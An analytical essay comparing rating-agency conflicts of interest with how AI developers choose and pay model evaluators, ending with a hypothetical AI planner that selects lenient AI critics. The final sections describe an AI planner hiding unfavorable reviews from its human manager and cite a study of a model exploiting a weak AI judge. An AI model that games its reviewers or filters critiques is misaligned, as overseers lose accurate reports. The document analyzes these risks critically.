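The NAIC disclosed its proposed charges in 2017, four years before they took effect. An insurer that had filled the old BB category with BB-minus bonds, which pay more interest, faced a higher charge on them, while one that owned BB-plus bonds faced a lower charge, though both had the same need for confidentiality. Drexler and Polacek calculated how much the new rules would add to each insurer's charge on the bonds it held at the end of 2017, before it had much chance to adjust, and tested whether the insurers with the largest increases went on to use more private ratings.

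Starting in 2018, among insurers with more than $1 billion of assets, those whose average charge rose more held a larger share of their assets in privately rated bonds. At the peak in 2021, each additional percentage point on the charge was associated with about 11 percentage points more of assets in these bonds. The increases in the charge differed little among these insurers, averaging 0.37 points for the most affected tenth and 0.17 points for the least affected tenth. That gap of 0.2 points implies a difference in privately rated bonds of about 2 percent of assets. Small insurers showed no clear response.

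A study by Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that insurers hit harder by the reform moved toward privately rated bonds. They found inflated ratings even when they compared bonds from the same issuer. They calculated that much of the reform's apparent improvement in insurers' portfolios disappeared once they adjusted for the inflated ratings.

Capital incentives therefore seem to have caused some of the growth in private ratings. They may have caused more than these comparisons suggest, because every insurer, including the least affected, benefited from extra notches under the new scale. But the difference between more and less affected insurers had disappeared by 2025, when privately rated holdings were ten times their earlier level. Either the less affected insurers had caught up for the same reason, or something else, such as the general growth of private lending, had become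 the main cause.

### More yield, more defaults and fewer buyers

Drexler and Polacek next asked whether the private grades were too high. They compared about 57,000 bonds and asset-backed securities that life insurers bought from 2020 to 2025, of which 14 percent had private ratings. The spread over Treasury bonds was 1.26 percentage points wider on privately rated bonds than on publicly rated bonds with the same grade and similar terms. Among publicly rated bonds, the gap in spread between A-minus and BBB-minus, which is three notches lower, is about the same. On a $100 million bond, the insurer would earn an extra $1.26 million a year without needing more capital.

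The gap varied widely by type of bond. It was 2.22 points for bonds sold publicly but rated privately, and only 0.59 points for private placements, which made up about half of the privately rated bonds. For privately placed asset-backed securities, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

Investors want a higher yield on bonds that are hard to sell as well as on riskier ones, so a higher yield doesn't prove that a rating is inflated. Drexler and Polacek therefore checked which of the bonds bought from 2020 to 2024 had defaulted by 2025, counting a bond as defaulted if an insurer reported it in the NAIC's lowest category.

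| | Private ratings that defaulted | Public ratings that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | 0.88% (34 bonds) | 0.17% (53 bonds) |
| Below investment grade | 1.32% (30 bonds) | 1.65% (119 bonds) |
| All | 1.04% (64 bonds) | 0.46% (172 bonds) |

After adjustment for the bonds' grades and other characteristics, the estimated overall gap was 0.5 percentage points, which was only marginally significant. The gap is equivalent to about one notch, since 0.51 percent of BBB companies and 1.17 percent of BBB-minus companies default within three years.

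For the safer half of the sample, the gap was 1.3 points, which they equate to three notches. They call this the result for investment-grade bonds, although the estimate in their table comes from bonds rated BBB-plus or better. They say using the usual investment-grade cutoff gives a similar result. The raw gap for investment-grade bonds is 0.71 points, so the three-notch figure depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. It is also based on only a few dozen defaults. They found no gap for the riskier half.

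The yields at which insurers sold bonds provide a measure of liquidity. Privately rated bonds sold at yields about 0.11 percentage points further above their original level than publicly rated ones did. Selling the industry's entire holding of a bond added another 0.36 points. These two liquidity effects total 0.47 points, a little over a third of the 1.26-point gap. One notch of extra default risk would account for roughly another 0.57 points.

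The private rating itself may cause some of that illiquidity, since buyers will pay less for a bond if they can't see its rating or don't trust it. But a rating that accurately reflects default risk is not inflated just because the bond is hard to sell. The default data for the full sample support about one notch of inflation, whereas treating the whole yield gap as inflation would give three.

### The Columbia study

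Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School reached a harsher conclusion in *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), using insurers' annual filings, which have identified privately rated bonds since 2018. Insurers' holdings of these bonds grew from $46 billion to $481 billion over that period, according to *Institutional Investor*.

Li, Oh and Ricciardi found that, among bonds with the same grade, insurers were about twice as likely to later record an impairment on those that were privately rated, meaning that they no longer expected to recover the bond's full value. The impairment rate for these bonds was still below 1 percent, but those were fairly good years for borrowers. Privately rated bonds were also downgraded less often.

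To convert the excess impairments among private ratings into notches, the three researchers measured how much impairments rise from one grade to the next among publicly rated bonds. The excess was equivalent to two or three notches. They then lowered every private rating by two notches and calculated that insurers would be required to hold about $4.5 billion more capital.

They also followed bonds that moved from a grade set by the NAIC's analysts to a private rating. Upgrades outnumbered downgrades by more than four to one. An earlier NAIC report had similarly found that private ratings of 109 securities averaged 2.74 notches above the NAIC's grades, according to FI Desk's *Rules & Ratings*. The NAIC withdrew that report for further editing after the industry objected and has not published a new version.

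These comparisons have the advantage of holding the bond fixed, but they don't show that any agency was lenient. An insurer has a reason to seek another opinion only if it is unhappy with the NAIC's grade, so even honest agencies would produce mostly upgrades. That would be rating shopping by the investor, and it would reduce required capital just as a looser agency standard would.

The Chicago and Columbia studies estimate that privately rated investments make up 8 and 12 percent of insurers' portfolios, respectively. The dollar amounts are nearly the same, $478 billion in one and $481 billion in the other, but the studies divide them by different totals. Drexler and Polacek's Chicago study uses all the assets in insurers' general accounts, including mortgages and other investments, while the Columbia study counts only rated bonds and similar debt. The percentages imply totals of about $6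 trillion and $4 trillion, which fits with bonds making up over 60 percent of the industry's assets.

### KBRA's reply

KBRA has a large business in private ratings and an interest in defending them, but its reply, by Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), raises serious points. An impairment is an accounting judgment, and an insurer can record one on a bond that never defaults. The Columbia study counts a loss of one dollar the same as a loss of millions. It also lowers all private ratings by two notches, although its strongest results come from bonds below investment grade, which are only about 10 percent of the total.

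The objection to using impairments has weakened since KBRA made it in June 2026. Drexler and Polacek used defaults instead and still found a gap. Insurers also decide when to record an impairment, and one that had sought out a generous rating would be unlikely to write the bond down quickly, so the Columbia measure could understate the problem.

The objection about where the effect lies is now stronger, because the Columbia results are strongest below investment grade, where Drexler and Polacek found no extra defaults. The figure of three notches appears in both studies, but their results differ on which bonds have inflated grades. With so few losses to study, it is safer to conclude that private grades have been too high on average than to apply a correction of two or three notches to any given bond.

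The Columbia data also don't show which agency issued each rating, so the gap could come mostly from one very lenient agency or from slight leniency at all of them. KBRA says it uses the same methods and committees for public and private ratings. Morningstar makes a similar claim and called the study "severely flawed". Egan-Jones declined to comment.

Cox and colleagues' claim about the overall amount is well supported. The figure they take from the study, about $4 billion, is roughly 0.5 percent of the industry's capital. ICLE's *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency* similarly found that insurers with more private debt do not look financially weaker. But its measure of weakness relies on indicators such as profitability, and risky bonds with high yields can make an insurer look profitable until they default. An industry average is also weak evidence about an insurer with private ratings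 on a fifth or more of its rated portfolio.

A Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper had raised a different concern in October 2025. *The transformation of the life insurance industry* (Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues, 2025) examines insurers' shift into riskier and more opaque assets and what it means for the financial system. Harris and Healy (2025), in *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*, reported the paper's warning that ratings on private loans held by US insurers may have been systematically inflated, which could make "fire sales" more likely in a crisis. If agencies downgraded many private bonds at once, several insurers could need capital at the same time and try to sell bonds that few others want. Those sales could make a capital shortfall that would be modest in normal times much more expensive.

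### When the user also wants a high grade

Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings were lower when investors paid for them. Drexler and Polacek point out that such research assumes investors want ratings to help them decide what to buy. A life insurer may already have decided what to buy and need the rating mainly for its regulator.

The default results support this. Private ratings predicted default when bonds with the same grade were compared, but not when bonds with the same yield were. Buyers had apparently recognized the extra risk and demanded a higher yield for it. An insurer could therefore earn the interest on a riskier bond while holding only the capital required for a safer one.

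This is close to the situation in Opp and colleagues' model, where a rule makes a high grade valuable whether or not anyone believes it. Having the investor pay instead of the issuer doesn't help, because both gain from leniency. Regulators and policyholders need the grade to be accurate, because policyholders rely on the capital behind their claims, but neither group chooses or pays the agency.

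### A power to contest ratings

Regulators have gradually stopped accepting private ratings without question. Since 2022 insurers have had to file a report explaining the agency's reasoning for each one. Since 2024 a bond without that report has received a grade equivalent to CCC and a capital charge of 23.8 percent. In November 2024 the NAIC adopted a procedure for contesting individual ratings, whether public or private, effective January 1, 2026.

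The procedure did not start on time because the NAIC first had to build the software. NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026) record that the basic system was operational and mention no rating that regulators had contested. A data breach in June led some agencies to cut off their data feeds and the NAIC to suspend all rating-based grades for weeks. Drexler and Polacek suggest that the new power helped reduce the reform's effect on private ratings by 2025, but it can only have done so because insurers expected it.

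A challenge begins when a regulator or NAIC analyst flags a rating that looks unreasonable. If a committee of NAIC staff agrees, insurers that own the bond have 45 days to send information, or 90 with an extension. The committee then sets its own grade. It can ask for the agency's rating to be removed only if the two grades differ by at least three notches. A panel of state regulators makes the final decision after hearing from the insurer and, if the insurer wishes, the agency.

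That threshold is high compared with the rating inflation researchers have estimated. If an agency rates a $100 million bond BBB and the committee thinks it deserves BB-plus, the rating stands because the grades are only two notches apart. The insurer then holds $1.5 million of capital instead of $3.15 million. An agency could rate every bond two notches too high without losing a challenge. Even when regulators remove a rating, the insurer can use one from another agency if it has one.

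The NAIC expects to use the power in "only the most egregious circumstances" and will publish anonymized summaries. It is also working on a way to vet the agencies themselves and might bar those with persistent problems. Some critics object that only the SEC may regulate rating agencies. The NAIC replies that it would only be deciding which ratings to rely on.

Fitch has proposed copying European and British bank regulators, who set the regulatory value of each of an agency's grades according to how often bonds with that grade have defaulted. If 1.17 percent of an agency's BBB bonds defaulted within three years, regulators would treat its BBB as a BBB-minus. Insurers could still choose and pay the agency, but they would gain much less from its leniency. Fitch would probably benefit, since it has a longer record than its newer competitors. The idea is sound where there are enough defaults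 to count, but an agency with 500 private BBB bonds would expect only about three defaults in three years if its grades were accurate, and about six if they were one notch too high.

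## How AI developers choose and pay their evaluators

Developers have invited or paid for most outside evaluations of their AI models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that the leading developers largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results. Before 2008, bond issuers needed a rating from a recognized agency to reach many buyers, but AI developers have mostly been free to release models that no outsider has examined.

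In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators have access close to an employee's, so they may see a model while it is still in training. When the companies made the promises, they were under public and political pressure, and AI agents had recently broken into government data and other outside systems. Anthropic made its first agreement with a company that already had a large business built on Anthropic's products.

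### Anthropic and Accenture

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models. Faculty, a British AI company that Accenture finished buying six months earlier (Accenture, 2026), leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will attack models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended, and test the safeguards against misuse. Embedded evaluators can also follow decisions about how a company builds and releases its models, question staff, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.

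Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. These spending plans do not show how much Accenture will earn from evaluating Anthropic.

Anthropic will fund its independent evaluator directly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company said that pooled or government money would be a better source, but that neither existed yet. It also acknowledged that nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings. Anthropic was unusually open about the conflict of interest, but openness does not reduce an evaluator's wish to keep a client.

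Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a bigger conflict of interest than the fee. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced a joint business group with Accenture, which planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Anthropic's chief executive called this the tool's largest deployment ever. The companies also planned to sell a joint product to corporate technology chiefs and invest together in a center for designing new products. Accenture therefore earns more when businesses trust Claude enough to adopt it, and a report that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales even if Anthropic never complained.

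A partnership with a developer can make it profitable for an evaluator to soften a report when evaluation fees alone would not. Under the earlier inequality, shading an opinion is profitable when F > d × R. Suppose an evaluator would gain $1 million in future evaluation fees (F) by softening a report, with an 8 percent chance of exposure (d) and $20 million of future profit at risk (R). The expected loss is $1.6 million, so honesty is more profitable. Now suppose the evaluator also has a partnership with the developer worth $10 million, and a harsh report would carry a 10 percent risk of ending it. Softening the report would save another $1 million on average, which raises F to $2 million and makes dishonesty more profitable.

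In Mathis and colleagues' model, a rating agency's other business helped keep it honest, because it would lose that income if it were caught being dishonest. Business with the company being evaluated can have the opposite effect if a harsh report would put that business at risk.

Accenture's size is some protection, because with revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, it does not need Anthropic to survive, and a scandal over a dishonest evaluation could alarm its other clients. It also has a similar partnership with OpenAI, announced a few days before Anthropic's, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). That partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but gives it an interest in businesses trusting both companies' models. None of this shows that Accenture has softened any finding.

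### OpenAI's terms, and the dispute over publication

OpenAI also pays some evaluators. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it wrote that it offers outside assessors money or free use of its models, that some decline the offer, and that payment never depends on the result. It also reviews what they plan to publish, checking for confidential information and factual errors.

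Paying evaluators regardless of the result removes one of the worst features of mortgage ratings, where the agency usually collected its full fee only if it issued the rating. But evaluators still have a reason to seek the next contract. If a contract is worth $500,000 a year and a harsh report would lose the next one, writing that report would cost the evaluator $500,000, even though it would still be paid for this year's work.

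A developer's funding of an evaluation may also go undisclosed. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written for the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying, and Epoch later said its contract had prevented it from telling them sooner. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, and nobody has shown that it broke that agreement.

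By October 2026, the main dispute was over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The fear is reasonable, since an account of how a company trains its models could help its rivals. But a developer that can remove trade secrets from a report may also be able to remove embarrassing findings, and readers usually cannot tell which of the two a redaction hides.

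### METR: no fee, but access at the developer's discretion

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Its money comes from donations, including about $17 million it announced in 2024. Accenture alone plans to invest more than ten times that amount in evaluation each year.

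Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. METR, which had worked on several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the nonprofit SecureBio as an evaluator alongside Accenture, and mentions early talks with several others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

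Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks in its offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). METR can therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion but may have to leave out some of the evidence for it.

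If a report marks its redactions, readers know that evidence is missing, which investors in mortgage bonds often did not know. But readers still cannot check the conclusions the evaluator drew from that evidence. The more a developer redacts, the more readers have to rely on the evaluator's competence and independence.

An unpaid evaluator can still lose access by being harsh. METR could not do this work without access that Anthropic controls and could decline to renew. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) treats this as a separate kind of dependence. It classifies a donor's grant as under the evaluator's control while the grant lasts, but credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

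Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access that the tests needed were at most partially independent. This follows partly from how the study defines independence, which includes being able to keep testing without a provider's approval. Even so, a ban on fees would not fix this lack of control.

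METR and Accenture differ in expertise, reputation and commercial interests besides payment, so even if METR's reports turned out to be franker, that would not show that payment was the reason. No study yet appears to link who pays or selects an AI evaluator to what the evaluator finds. Kalkar and colleagues list the effect of conflicts of interest on AI evaluators' judgments among the subjects that need research.

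Researchers could study the effect of developer payment by copying Jiang and colleagues' comparison of Moody's and S&P. Two evaluators would assess the same model at the same time, one paid by the developer and one not, and later incidents would help show which was more accurate. But there are few evaluators to compare, they often run different tests, and serious incidents may be too rare to settle a disagreement.

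### Publishing the best of many scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) measured the effects of selective publication more directly. It studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score on a scale like the one used in chess, where a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the time.

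LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, let developers test many unreleased versions of a model privately and make only the strongest public. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Most people looking at the leaderboard did not know how many other versions had been tested.

To see how much luck was involved, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 17 points apart, and four other models ranked between them. If 27 equally good variants had scores with a typical error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, for the same reason that the highest of several honest credit ratings tends to be too high. Using a simulation, Singh and colleagues estimated a much larger advantage of about 100 points from testing ten variants.

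LMArena objected that the simulation treated real differences in quality as luck. If one of ten variants is truly better, a developer that releases it has improved its product and deserves the higher score. LMArena also said that it listed scores only for publicly released models, and that new votes after release would correct a lucky initial score. These are good objections to the 100-point figure, but they do not remove the problem altogether, because the identical copies could not have differed in quality, and new votes correct a score only after enough people have voted.

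Private testing also gives developers more data from the site, an advantage that new votes would not correct. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30 percent. A developer with more of this data can learn what the site's voters like and train its models to produce it.

An experimental version of one of Meta's Llama 4 models, tuned for conversation, reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard, but the version Meta released to the public later ranked around thirtieth. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer and that LMArena was changing its rules to prevent such confusion. The change came a few weeks before *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, and LMArena continued to defend private testing afterward.

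Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on LMArena. LMArena also had its own interests, because it became a company in 2025 and began selling evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks.

Many people rely on leaderboard scores, as they do on bond ratings, without seeing the work behind them. In this case, letting developers test in private and choose what to release was enough to make the published scores too high, even without leniency or a fee. A public record of every test would let readers account for this selection, even if developers kept the details of their unreleased models secret.

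### What the new laws leave open

US lawmakers have begun to require evaluations, or to decide who is qualified to do them. Many of the laws and bills refer to independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies that a public authority would designate to check AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues describe the main provisions:

| Law or bill | Must a developer be evaluated? | Who may evaluate? |
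|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Independent, qualified professionals |
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | No | IVOs designated by a state agency |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every six months | IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce |

Illinois requires developers to be evaluated, but its requirement that the auditor be independent and qualified does not by itself prevent a developer from choosing the auditor. California's designation process assesses evaluators' expertise, independence and methods, but developers can ignore it. The federal bill would require developers to be evaluated and evaluators to be licensed.

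A license limits the developer to approved evaluators but still lets it choose among them. Moody's, S&P and Fitch were all NRSROs, and arrangers could still choose whichever was most lenient. A Connecticut pilot program goes a little further by letting the state select up to five IVOs, though a developer might still be able to shop among them.

Developers choose and pay for their own evaluations, and no public fund exists to do either for them. Unless Illinois creates a way to assign auditors before 2028, its developers will probably hire their own. The audit requirement will also guarantee demand for auditors, including careless ones. If a favorable audit brought a legal benefit, such as permission to release an AI system, the pressure for leniency would increase, as in Opp and colleagues' model, because the developer would want the result even if nobody believed it.

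### Terms for independence, and who writes them

Contracts could close some of the gaps. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry, in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for developers to shop for a favorable auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

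They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit relied on what the company said. The lowest level matches the best current practice. The highest level, which is not yet feasible, would allow an auditor to rule out significant deception by the company. Without these levels, an honest auditor with little access can publish a reassuring report that looks the same as a thorough one.

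The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, has a standard for individual evaluations called AEF-1. Stosz and colleagues, who wrote it in 2025, set minimum conditions for access to the model, computing power and time, and for the evaluator's freedom to decide what to test and how to present the results. Under the standard, people should not take part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. AEF-1 protects well against evaluations too hurried or restricted to find anything. But an evaluation can meet all of these conditions even if the evaluator hopes the developer will hire it again.

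The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further on commercial ties. It calls for embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control and to have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer, which should not own or govern them. The letter does not rule out payment, but it says no payment should depend on what the evaluators find.

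The group published the letter on the same day that Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. The letter does not define "significant", but a joint business group and Anthropic's largest Claude Code deployment would very likely count. Anthropic published its own criteria four weeks later, including that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could do a lot of business with Anthropic without depending on it, and so meet this condition but not the letter's.

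The people proposing these terms have interests of their own. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the group's members belong to one network supported by donors from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on preventing disasters caused by AI. His examples are a METR board member who had also been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator, and the head of a third organization, Guidelight, who had worked for OpenAI and a donor advisory group.

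Overlapping careers do not prove that any finding was biased, and in a field this new, the people who understand the models have often worked for the companies that make them. The criticism is strongest as a warning about relying on several evaluators who think alike. Three evaluators who share training, friends and donors may also share mistakes, so a developer that hires all three gets less protection than it would from three independent ones. An evaluator could also have a reason to find danger if its donors fear catastrophe, much as an investor-paid rating agency can lean toward the ratings its subscribers want.

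Some of those who propose alternatives have similar interests. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI systems, and two of Kalkar's co-authors organized a testing initiative that their paper recommends building on. Disclosure helps readers allow for such interests, but readers still have to judge by how much.

### A common fund that assigns evaluators

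Kalkar and colleagues propose that someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluator. They compare the present system with issuer-pays credit ratings, and say that banks refused an AAA rating simply went to another agency. This simplifies what happened before 2008, since agencies also adjusted their own standards to keep clients. But the proposal would weaken both the developer's motive to shop for a favorable evaluator and the evaluator's motive to adjust its standards.

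An oversight body would first decide which evaluators were qualified for which kinds of work. A separately governed fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from developers on a sliding scale, then choose and pay an evaluator for each assignment. The board in the failed Senate proposal would have assigned raters to structured deals in much the same way. Evaluators would compete by submitting plans for the work. The administrator would compare prices only among those with adequate plans, expertise and security, and would rotate assignments or hold a competition when several met those requirements. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but could not choose the replacement.

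The evaluator would receive its pay in stages, for example after it had collected its data, handed over evidence that others could inspect, and submitted its final assessment. It would earn no more for a favorable result or for finding extra faults. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not easily reward evaluators for reaching conclusions it liked.

| Power | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | The proposed fund |
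|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Developers, through compulsory fees |
| Choosing the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | The fund administrator |
| Supplying information | Anthropic | Anthropic | The developer, with an arbitrator for disputes over access |
| Deciding on publication | No agreed standard | METR, subject to redactions | Full findings to regulators; a more limited account to the public |
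| Gaining from a good result | Anthropic, and Accenture through its Claude business | Anthropic | The developer |

Developers would still hold the information that evaluators need. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share it, and would let an evaluator report insufficient evidence as a finding in its own right. Without the second rule, a developer could get a clean report by withholding damaging information. An issuer of structured bonds could similarly prevent an unwanted rating by withholding information.

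The fund resembles the reform in Gujarat, where a central fund paid auditors whom the plants had not chosen. It would also reserve money for repeat evaluations that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. The oversight body would examine a random sample of completed work. Without these checks, an evaluator with a guaranteed payment might do as little as possible. But repeating the work is a better check on a fixed test than on an estimate of a rare disaster.

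The existing institutions that Kalkar and colleagues cite are precedents for parts of the plan. US public companies and brokers must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors. This is a precedent for collecting the money but not for assigning the evaluator, because companies still hire their own auditors. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms. Meta therefore cannot simply take the money back after an unwelcome decision, but the Oversight Board still relies on Meta to refill the trust.

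The fund would also make evaluators answer to a new customer. If an administrator assigned work partly based on quality reviews, it could end up favoring evaluators who shared the oversight body's views about which risks matter. Independent governance and published rules would make this harder, but Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts are more difficult to detect than financial ones.

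### The case for letting developers choose

Developers' best argument for choosing their own evaluators is that expertise is scarce. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the science of evaluation as well as its independence. Hardly anyone can judge whether a model might help someone design a biological weapon, for instance, and a lottery could assign that job to a team with different expertise. Developers also see evaluators' work up close and may know which ones find real problems, but that knowledge would usually let them pick the most lenient evaluator too.

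Security is a stronger objection to assigning evaluators. An evaluator with an employee's access may learn how a company trains its models or where its defenses are weak, and one careless or disloyal person could do great damage. A company with no say over who evaluates it has good reason to restrict what any evaluator can see. An assigned evaluator could therefore be more independent but less well informed, like an investor-paid rating agency that works only from public accounts. Security vetting and a right to object on specific grounds would address much of this concern without giving the developer a free choice.

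Kalkar and colleagues put the average time between a leading developer's model releases at about two months, so a month of bidding and assignment would use up half of that time before testing began. A fund could avoid this delay by assigning an evaluator to a company for a year or two instead of to each model. The evaluator would also have time to learn how the company works, though it might become attached to its client, as rating agencies seem to have done over long relationships.

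When Britain's financial regulator wants an outside expert to review a firm, either the regulator or the firm may appoint the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. An AI regulator could adopt a similar compromise. It could let a developer keep the evaluators it trusts with its secrets, but appoint another evaluator itself when the stakes are high or the first report looks doubtful. A second opinion from Egan-Jones seems to have improved S&P's ratings, but Egan-Jones could work from published accounts. A second AI evaluator would need much of the same access as the first, and the developer would have to grant that access even when it expected an unfavorable report.

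## When an AI planner chooses who summarizes or criticizes its plan

Suppose a water utility asks an AI system, the planner, to plan the replacement of the software that runs its pumps. The planner produces 400 pages on schedules, suppliers, testing and backups. The manager who must approve the plan can't read all of it, so the planner calls one AI model to write a two-page summary and another to look for flaws. The manager decides based on what they write.

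The planner has most of the powers that an arranger had over a mortgage rating, though nobody pays a fee. It chooses the critic, words the request, supplies the documents and passes on the result. Simple versions already exist. In *CoWriter* (2026), a writing system, a lead agent calls a reviewer on demand and relays its comments to the user. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's programming tool, advises users to name a reviewer themselves to be sure it runs.

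### What could take the place of a fee

A rating agency that displeased an arranger lost revenue, and an AI critic that displeases a planner might not be called again. Brundage and colleagues warn that human auditors may feel that future work or access depends on favorable findings, and repeat business is income for a person or company that sells reviews. The pressure on an AI critic is less obvious, because many models keep no memory between calls and gain nothing from being called again. The prospect of another call would influence the critic only if something in its instructions or training gave it a reason to care.

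If developers reward a critic according to how useful the planner found its reviews, training will lead the critic to write more reviews that the planner approves of. This is the closest equivalent to rating catering, because the critic's own standard changes.

The company that operates the system could also weaken review without changing any critic. Suppose it has twenty critics, and ten object to 10 percent of plans while the other ten object to 30 percent. Objections delay projects, so the company keeps only the ten critics that cause the least delay. The average objection rate then falls from 20 to 10 percent. This is rating shopping spread over many plans, and it is harmful only if the stricter critics were often right.

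Some AI critics are more lenient than others. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve AI agents graded one another's answers, and the agents with better answers tended to give lower grades (a correlation of −0.69). A company that keeps the most generous critics may therefore also be keeping the weaker ones, though this result doesn't establish that strict graders are more accurate.

### Seeking approval or repeating what worked

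An AI planner can end up with lenient critics in two ways. It may seek approval by predicting which critic is least likely to object and calling that one. Or it may only repeat what people accepted before. If the same critic reviewed most of the thirty approved plans in its records, it calls that critic for the next plan too.

The two planners could leave identical records, so an investigator would need an experiment to tell them apart, such as adding a critic described as rarely objecting. A planner that seeks approval should switch to the new critic, while one that repeats past choices should stay with the old one. The result affects the remedy, because deleting the history of past approvals would stop the repetition but do little about a planner that works out which critics are lenient.

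A planner can find a weak critic through repetition, without any such prediction. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge's verdict as the only reward. Some judges accepted junk, such as a lone bracket, as a correct answer. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model exploited the judge, it first adopted the junk answer with the highest product of two rates: how often the model already produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted which junk answer came first in only six of those runs.

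The same arithmetic could apply to the choice of critic. Suppose a planner sends 20 percent of its plans to critic A and 2 percent to critic B, and that A approves 60 percent of those it receives and B 90 percent. Out of 100 plans, A approves 12 and B about two. Training on approvals would first strengthen the planner's tendency to call A, even though B is more lenient. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a pattern with a higher acceptance rate later became dominant, so the planner might eventually move to B. But the researchers had planted the junk answers in the model's earlier training to make them common enough to study. Nobody has shown that a planner's choice of critics follows the same rule.

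### Five critics and one serious flaw

Now suppose the pump plan has a serious flaw: the utility would switch off the old controls before anyone had tested the new ones in a flood. Five critics are available, and each misses the flaw with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If the manager assigns one critic, it misses the flaw 20 percent of the time. If the planner can consult all five and show only the most favorable review, the manager gets a clean review whenever at least one critic misses the flaw. The chance of that is

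1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

A manager who read all five reviews would fail to hear of the flaw only if every critic missed it, which happens about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵). The critics write the same reviews in both situations, and only the choice of which reviews to show differs.

The manager should therefore trust a clean review less when the planner selected it. If one plan in ten has such a flaw and critics never raise false alarms, a clean review from an assigned critic lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If the planner instead picks the most favorable of five reviews, a clean review lowers the chance only to about 7 percent.

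False alarms give the planner a respectable reason to filter reviews. If each of the five critics independently objects to 10 percent of sound plans, 41 percent of sound plans will draw at least one objection. A manager who stopped work for every objection would get little done. Someone has to sort the serious objections from the trivial ones, but someone other than the planner can do it.

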